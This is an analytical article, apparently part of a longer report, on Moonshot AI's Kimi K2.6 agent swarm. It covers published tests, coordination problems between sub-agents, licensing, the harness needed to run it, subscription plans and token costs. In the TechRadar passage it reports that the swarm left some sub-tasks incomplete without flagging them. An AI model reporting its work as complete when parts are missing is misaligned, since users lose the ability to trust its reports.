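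Stork.AI's complaint is more believable because the rest of its article is close to an advertisement. A notary might not mind sharing a layout with 19 competitors, and a uniform template reduces the risk of a broken page. But someone selling the pages as individual designs would have to give K2.6 much more specific instructions. *Kimmy K2.6 Agent Swarm Launches Web Agency in 40 Minutes* also warns that page styling can break when the instructions aren't precise.

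### A literature review from 40 papers

Moonshot AI used K2.5's swarm to write a 100-page literature review from 40 social psychology PDFs. Several sub-agents each wrote different sections, and the swarm combined them into a two-column document with citations and a reference list. The same example appears on the K2.6 help page as K2.6's work, and again on the current page, which covers the swarm on K3. The task and page count are the same each time, so this is probably still the K2.5 run, and it isn't good evidence about either later model.

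Moonshot published a link to the result, so readers can examine it themselves. One writer interviewed for *TreeWriter* (2026), a study of an AI writing tool, complained that AI tools sometimes cite fake or incorrect references. Invented references are easy to spot here because every paper in the list should match one of the 40 PDFs, unless the swarm also searched for others. It takes longer to check whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it. A reader could check 50 citations chosen at random, and if all 50 were right, the error rate would probably be below 6 percent. Moonshot hasn't reported a check of this kind.

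The 40 papers were probably too long to fit in one agent's context window, so an agent writing about how the whole field has changed would have to rely partly on other agents' notes.

### Putting the parts together

Suppose ten sub-agents each write one section of such a review. One calls a concept "social identity" and another calls it "group identification". One reports that an experiment had 120 participants, counting everyone recruited, and another reports 112, counting only those who finished. Each section is correct by itself, but together they appear to describe two concepts and disagree about the size of the experiment.

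Human writers in the *TreeWriter* study also described keeping terms, arguments and flow consistent across sections as a persistent challenge. A single AI agent can have the same problem. *An Agentic Multi-Agent Architecture for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026) reports that when one model wrote a whole risk assessment, page eight might contradict page three. Dividing the work among six agents helped, but giving all six a shared record that they could read and change helped more. The developers saw this while building the system and didn't run a controlled test. Still, their experience suggests that a shared record would help K2.5's sub-agents, which see only their own assignments, write a long report.

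*Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) describes a document-writing system that deliberately limits parallel work. It drafts separate sections at the same time, but answers the questions within each section in order, so that each answer can use the same terms and figures as the ones before it. People can also correct the work at three points. The system does split up the reading, because it can find one blank in a form without knowing what goes in another. On one document, it found all 32 places that needed an answer when it read in short pieces, but only 30 when the pieces were about three times as long. Reading in short pieces was also 5.7 times faster.

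The orchestrator could even out ten writing styles by rewriting everything. If the literature review has 700 words per page, it contains about 92,000 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, a complete rewrite takes half an hour, while the other agents sit idle. Using a template or Skill takes much less time, but it works better for making headings, citations and tone consistent than for improving how one paragraph leads to the next.

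Sub-agents writing different sections may each explain the same famous experiment, because none of them can check whether another section already has. This wastes space, and readers may mistake three descriptions of one study for three studies. An outline that assigns each experiment to a section prevents most of this repetition, but the orchestrator has to identify the experiments before the writing starts.

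An interface is the point where one part of a program uses another. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) gives an example in which one agent writes a lookup function that returns a list, while another writes code that expects a dictionary, which stores data differently. The two edits combine without warning, and the program fails. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar case in which one agent renames a field while another keeps using the old name.

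A final review often can't repair this. *CoAgent* (2026), on how several agents can safely change the same system, notes that ordinary merging tools detect only overlapping text. A reviewer has to work out what each author intended from the combined code, and usually can't. Conflicts can arise even when every agent has its own files. In one of the paper's examples, one agent repairs a live service while another sets up a test copy of it. They change different things, but the second agent reads a setting before the first has corrected it, so the copy doesn't match the repaired service.

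The same can happen with office files. In the semiconductor example, a sub-agent could copy a return of 14 percent from the spreadsheet onto a slide just before another sub-agent corrected the spreadsheet to 11 percent. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* treats such conflicts as a scheduling problem. Agents working at the same time get parts that don't overlap, and an agent changing something that others depend on goes first. The swarm would therefore finish the spreadsheet before starting the slides, losing some of the time that parallel work saves.

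Letting agents talk to each other doesn't solve the problem by itself. *CooperBench* (2026) gave pairs of coding agents more than 600 tasks with potentially conflicting features and let them exchange messages as they worked. On average, their success rate was 30 percent lower than when one agent did both jobs. Kimi's orchestrator has an advantage because it receives the whole request and can settle the interfaces before it delegates. But it has to include those decisions in the assignment of every sub-agent that needs them.

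Programmers can look for conflicts by running the combined program. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) uses hidden tests to find code changes that work separately but not together. A report that defines the same term in two ways produces no error message, so someone has to read it closely to notice.

### Separate items and connected arguments

The résumés avoid most of these difficulties. If one résumé uses "client" and the next uses "customer", no employer will see both. The applicant can also throw away the bad ones. If each of ten résumés has a 95 percent chance of being good, the applicant can expect nine or ten good ones. But an argument that depends on ten steps, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, has only about a 60 percent chance of holding up.

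Bhabra similarly recommends Doubleword's imitation of the swarm for work that is broad and easy to divide, such as auditing every file in a codebase, but not for deep, sequential work.

Moonshot's own list of suitable tasks is broader and includes bulk downloads, reading more than 100 documents, writing texts of more than 100,000 words, and restructuring code across many files. The first two fit the design well. A very long text fits if it is a directory or a set of country profiles, which readers consult one entry at a time. A ten-chapter history of one idea fits much less well, because later chapters depend on the conclusions of earlier ones. The swarm could still collect the sources for such a book and leave the writing to one agent.

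### Leiphone's browser-based macOS

In Leiphone's July 2026 test, the imitation of Apple's macOS was hard to assemble because the desktop, windows and apps all had to work together. The prompt required a round of criticism, so the test doesn't show that K2.6 would have reviewed its work without being told to.

The three reviewing agents divided their findings into high and medium priority. K2.6 then repaired the styling setup and the code for dragging windows, and added window animations. It also replaced some emoji icons with a single set of drawn icons to make the page look more uniform. In the finished version, the tester could open apps such as Finder, Safari, Calculator and Notes in overlapping windows.

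Leiphone's figures are too incomplete to confirm its judgment that a single agent would almost certainly have run out of context on this task. The three reviewers used about 91,500 tokens in total, roughly a third of K2.6's context window, but Leiphone gives no figures for the developers. It also describes no single-agent run to compare with the 53 minutes. Opening the apps shows that they exist, but a stricter test would have tried each of their functions.

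Leiphone doesn't name the software it used. K2.6 entered a "plan mode" and installed packages with the JavaScript tool npm, which also suggests that the software was a local coding tool rather than the hosted swarm.

### TechRadar's research task

In TechRadar's *Kimi AI review* from July 2026, the reviewer gave the hosted swarm a competitive research task, which it handled "reasonably well". But it left a few sub-tasks incomplete without flagging them, so the reviewer had to check the output by hand.

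One would expect this failure when an orchestrator receives only its sub-agents' reports, but the harness could reduce it. For example, a program can count the empty cells in a table of 50 competitors and list them at the top of the file, though it can't detect whether a paragraph about a competitor's strategy leaves out the most important product.

TechRadar doesn't report how many sub-tasks there were, so a few failures could mean three in 10 or three in 100. It recommends having a person check the results before anyone relies on them. It also found Kimi's tools for slides, documents, spreadsheets and websites less polished than the best in each category, though convenient to have in one place.

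KDnuggets published an article about trying Kimi Agent, but its author had no paid plan. The article took its findings on document work and coding from TechRadar, so the two articles count as one hands-on test.

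## Who can run the swarm and what it costs

Anyone can download K2.6, but the download contains only the model. The harness that starts up to 300 sub-agents and collects their reports runs on Moonshot's servers, and Moonshot sells access to it by subscription. Anyone running K2.6 on their own has to write a harness or find a substitute.

### What the licence allows

K2.6 has a modified MIT licence. The ordinary MIT licence lets people use, change and sell software as long as they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot's version also requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit "Kimi K2.6".

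Even those companies only have to credit Moonshot AI and don't owe it a fee. The licence for the original K2 sets the same thresholds and also covers products built on modified versions of the model. If K2.6's licence uses the same wording, a company can't avoid the credit by training the model further and renaming it. Later models may have different terms. The download page for the newest one, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists a separate licence named after that model.

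Hardware is a bigger obstacle than the licence. Even in the common four-bit compressed format, K2.6's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and every running agent needs more memory for its context. A copy of Moonshot AI's model card on a Dell page lists four compatible configurations, all data-centre servers with Nvidia or AMD chips. Most people who want K2.6 outside Moonshot's product will therefore use an inference company, which runs models on its servers and charges by the token.

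### Where Moonshot offers the swarm

Moonshot AI's help page lists the Kimi website and the phone app as ways to use the swarm. The company also advertises the swarm, with "300 agents", as part of *Kimi Work*, a desktop program that can read local folders and operate a browser.

The help page's list does not include the API, through which other companies' software can use Moonshot's models. Moonshot AI's release announcement offered the K2.6 model through the API and Kimi Code, its coding tool, but not the whole swarm. A developer who uses the API sends text and a list of tools and gets back text and tool calls. If K2.6 replies with 100 `assign_task` calls, the developer's own software has to start the 100 sub-agents. Bhabra likewise describes the weights as containing the skill of delegating but not the software that carries it out.

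Kimi Code is the closest thing to a harness that Moonshot has released. Around the time of K2.6's launch, it had a tool for starting individual sub-agents of three fixed types, according to Moonshot AI's *Agents and Subagents*. Moonshot AI's *Built-in tools*, a list from May 2026, still included no tool for starting a whole swarm.

*Built-in Tools*, Moonshot AI's current list of tools, includes `AgentSwarm`, which applies one prompt template to every item it is given. For the YouTube task, the template could be "Find the top three creators in {{item}}", with 100 niches as the items. Kimi Code starts a sub-agent for each item, waits for all of them to finish, and returns one combined report. Each call can use up to 128 sub-agents. By default, five start immediately and another starts every 0.7 seconds, so the last of 128 starts after about 86 seconds.

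This tool is simpler than the hosted swarm because all the new sub-agents in a call share a template and a type. It is also more robust in some ways than the tools in the K2.5 report. It stops any sub-agent that runs for more than two hours and reports it as failed, and it lets the main agent resume an existing sub-agent instead of starting again. The anonymous tutorial *AgentSwarm is not kimi swarm*, from Kimi CLI AgentSwarm Visual Course, examines the program and describes it as separate from the hosted swarm, with a similar philosophy but a different interface.

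### What someone running K2.6 would have to build

Someone who wanted to imitate the hosted product with the downloaded model would need at least the following:

- a loop for every agent that sends its transcript to the model, runs the tools the model asks for and adds the results
- code behind `create_subagent` and `assign_task`, so that each assignment starts a new agent with an empty context window
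- a search service, a browser and an isolated place to run code
- a scheduler that runs many agents at once without overloading the model server or the search service, and stops the ones that stall
- shared storage, and software to produce Word, Excel and PowerPoint files
- a way to handle more reports than fit in the orchestrator's 262,144-token window

Doubleword's open-source imitation provides much of this. By default, its orchestrator has the two delegation tools described in the K2.5 report. Users can also cap the number of agents or run the sub-agents on a cheaper model than the orchestrator. If a sub-agent fails, the program issues a warning and continues with partial coverage. If the orchestrator fails, the run stops with an error, so the user doesn't get an empty report that looks finished.

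The program comes with instructions for two jobs, auditing code and documenting it for newcomers. Any other job needs about 50 lines of new instructions and settings. Its tools can only read, so it can't produce the slides and spreadsheets that Moonshot advertises. Doubleword stopped serving K2.6 on 30 October 2026, so running the program with K2.6 now requires another provider or your own servers.

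### Subscriptions and credits

Access has become cheaper since January. The Decoder described the first swarm as a beta for paying users, with some free credits. In February, Moonshot offered it to top-tier subscribers. During the K2.6 period, Moonshot limited it to the Allegretto, Allegro and Vivace plans, which started at $39 a month. By August, the $19 Moderato plan also included it.

Moonshot has since replaced those four plans for new customers, although existing subscribers can keep theirs. All four new international plans in Moonshot's *Membership plans overview* include the swarm. The prices date from 19 October 2026.

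| Plan | Monthly price | Per month if paid yearly | Agent credits | Agent tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | $19 | $15 | standard amount | 2 |
| Pro | $39 | $31 | 2 times | 2 |
| Max | $99 | $79 | 5 times | 4 |
| Ultra | $199 | $159 | 10 times | 4 |

The credit multiples seem to refer to the Plus plan. If they do, buying more credits brings no discount, because each Plus-sized portion costs between $19 and $20 on every plan. Moonshot AI's separate price list for China, *Membership Subscription Benefits*, has five plans, and the smallest doesn't include the swarm.

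Credits are a monthly allowance that all of Kimi's paid features share. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Membership Credit System Update*, Moonshot deducts them based on the total number of input and output tokens a task uses. Unused credits expire at the end of the month. Moonshot AI's *Pricing details* says that a task will still finish if credits run out partway through, but the user then has to wait, upgrade or pay for extra usage before starting another. Users see their balance as a percentage, not a number of tokens, which makes it hard to predict what a swarm task will cost.

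In an older price table, from April 2026, Moonshot AI converted each plan's credits into a typical number of tasks, assuming the subscriber spent them all on one feature. The last row divides the monthly price by the number of swarm tasks.

| | Allegretto, $39 | Allegro, $99 | Vivace, $199 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent tasks | 150 | 360 | 720 |
| Swarm tasks | 50 | 120 | 240 |
| Price per swarm task | $0.78 | $0.83 | $0.83 |

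A typical swarm task therefore used three times as many credits as an ordinary agent task. People presumably give swarms larger jobs, so a swarm may not need three times as many tokens for the same job.

The same table lists limits of 4, 4 and 8 "concurrent subtasks" in the swarm, but Moonshot doesn't define the term. If these are sub-agents, no subscriber could have run more than eight at once, far below the advertised 300. If they are whole swarm runs, an Allegretto subscriber could have run four swarms at once but only two ordinary agents, which would be odd. The new plans no longer list concurrent subtasks.

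### Why many agents can use fewer tokens

A language model keeps no memory between steps, so the harness sends it the agent's whole transcript at every step. Each step costs more than the one before because the transcript keeps growing.

Suppose a task involves reading 12 pages of 1,000 tokens, one page per step. A single agent sends 1,000 tokens in the first step, 2,000 in the second, and so on up to 12,000 in the last, for a total of 78,000. If three sub-agents read four pages each, each sends 1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 = 10,000 tokens, for a total of 30,000. Even if the orchestrator needs another 5,000 to assign the work and read the reports, the swarm uses 35,000 tokens, less than half as many as the single agent.

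More generally, if *n* steps each add *a* tokens and *k* agents share the steps equally, the total input is:

Input = *a* · *n* · (*n*/*k* + 1) / 2

For one agent, this grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Splitting a long task among *k* agents cuts the total to nearly 1/*k* of the single-agent amount.

The formula holds only if the swarm does no extra work. Suppose the task has three pages to analyse, and an agent must read four pages of background before it can understand any of them. A single agent takes seven steps and sends 28,000 tokens. Three sub-agents each read the background and one page, taking five steps and sending 15,000 tokens, for a total of 45,000. The swarm therefore costs about 60 percent more, not counting the orchestrator.

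Prompt caching also narrows the gap, because the provider stores text it has already processed and charges less when the same text is sent again. For K2.7-Code, the programming variant of K2.6, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code Pricing Explained* lists $0.95 per million tokens of new input and $0.19 per million tokens of repeated input. At those prices, the single agent in the 12-page example costs about 1.6 times as much as the three sub-agents, compared with 2.6 times without caching.

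If a full K2.6 swarm of 300 sub-agents takes 13 steps per agent and every step adds 3,000 tokens, the sub-agents send about 82 million tokens, most of them repeated from earlier steps. At K2.7-Code's prices, that costs about $24, plus the cost of whatever the agents write. A single agent that took the same 3,900 steps and cleared its context window whenever it filled up would send half a window per step on average. That comes to about 511 million tokens and would cost about $106.

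That $24 is about 30 times what subscribers paid for a typical swarm task in April. Either the typical task used far fewer than 300 sub-agents or Moonshot charged subscribers much less than its API prices, and both are probably true.

The three sub-agents use fewer tokens because their transcripts are short, not because they run at the same time. A single agent that saved its notes and started a new transcript after every four pages would use about as few tokens, though it would take longer.

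### Doubleword's $6.70 audit

The most striking cost comparison for K2.6 comes from Doubleword's security audit of its own 2.4-million-token codebase, described earlier. Doubleword is an inference company, so it benefits if people run large swarms on cheap open models.

| | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus | Kimi K2.6 |
| Share of the code covered | about 7 percent | the full audit |
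| Tokens for the full audit | about 300 million, projected | 5.6 million, measured |
| Cost with prompt caching | about $300, projected | about $6.70 |
| Cost without prompt caching | about $1,800, projected | – |

The swarm made 348 requests, using 5.2 million input tokens at $0.95 per million and about 450,000 output tokens at $4 per million, for a total cost of $6.74.

The single agent's figures are much less certain because Doubleword never finished that audit. It extrapolated from a run that had used 27.7 million tokens to cover about 7 percent of the code. Simple scaling gives almost 400 million tokens for the whole audit, not 300 million, and Bhabra doesn't explain the difference. The $1,800 is the cost without caching, but the actual run used caching, and 95 percent of its tokens were cheap repeated input. The fairer comparison is therefore between $6.70 and about $300.

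Part of the remaining gap comes from the models' prices. The $1,800 projection implies an average price of $6 per million tokens for Claude Opus without caching. At that price, the swarm's 5.6 million tokens would have cost about $34. On that estimate, the swarm's way of working made the audit about nine times cheaper, and the cheaper model accounts for the rest of the saving.

Even a ninefold saving depends on comparing the swarm with an expensive way of using one agent. Doubleword gave the single agent a context window of a million tokens and let the transcript grow until it filled the window. A short script that started a new agent for every few files would have avoided most of the repeated reading without an orchestrator. Doubleword's program has a single-agent mode that could be used to test the same model both ways on a smaller codebase, but the published comparison doesn't use it.

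According to Doubleword, the swarm reported 18 confirmed vulnerabilities, at about 37 cents each. "Confirmed" means that the checking agents failed to refute them. Doubleword gives no count for the single agent, so readers can compare the cost of reading the code but not the cost of finding a real flaw.

### When a swarm costs more

No published test appears to have shown K2.6 using more tokens as a swarm than as a single agent on the same task. The evidence that swarms can cost more is indirect. Anthropic's teams of research agents used nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents, but that figure, much like Moonshot's three-to-one ratio, is an average over typical use. In *Claude Code Swarms*, Osmani says that teams of Claude Code agents that talk to one another cost more than ordinary sub-agents because each teammate is a separate instance, but he gives no measurements.

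These figures are consistent with Doubleword's. When one agent can answer a question in ten steps, its transcript stays short, so a swarm saves little rereading and mostly adds planning, reports and duplicated searches. An audit of 512 files involves much more rereading that a swarm can avoid. Someone choosing between a single agent and a swarm could run a tenth of the job both ways and compare the bills, but this would understate the single agent's cost per item in the full job, which rises as its transcript grows.

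### The swarm after K2.6

By August 2026, Moonshot AI had replaced K2.6 with K3 in the hosted swarm and was calling the product "K3 Swarm". The help page says K3 is better at large-scale search and batch processing but gives no figures for either.

K3 also costs more per token. Franzen reports that its successor, K3.1 Pro, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens through the API, one-third less than K3, which puts K3 at $3 and $15. If Doubleword's audit used the same number of tokens on each model, it would cost about $22 on K3 and $15 on K3.1 Pro. Subscribers may not notice the full difference, because Moonshot decides how many credits a K3 token uses. K3 is also harder to run independently, with a download of 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

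It is unclear whether K3.1 Pro has replaced K3 in the swarm. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model in October for the Kimi website, Kimi Work, Kimi Code and the API. Moonshot released the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot's plans page still refers to "K3 Swarm", but its prices date from four days before K3.1 Pro came out. K3 is therefore the last model Moonshot is known to have used in the swarm.

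The K2.6 swarm's April results are now harder to check because the Moonshot product that combined K2.6 with the company's harness has switched to a different model. The K2.6 weights are still available, but anyone trying to reproduce the 86.3 percent score on BrowseComp would first have to build their own harness.
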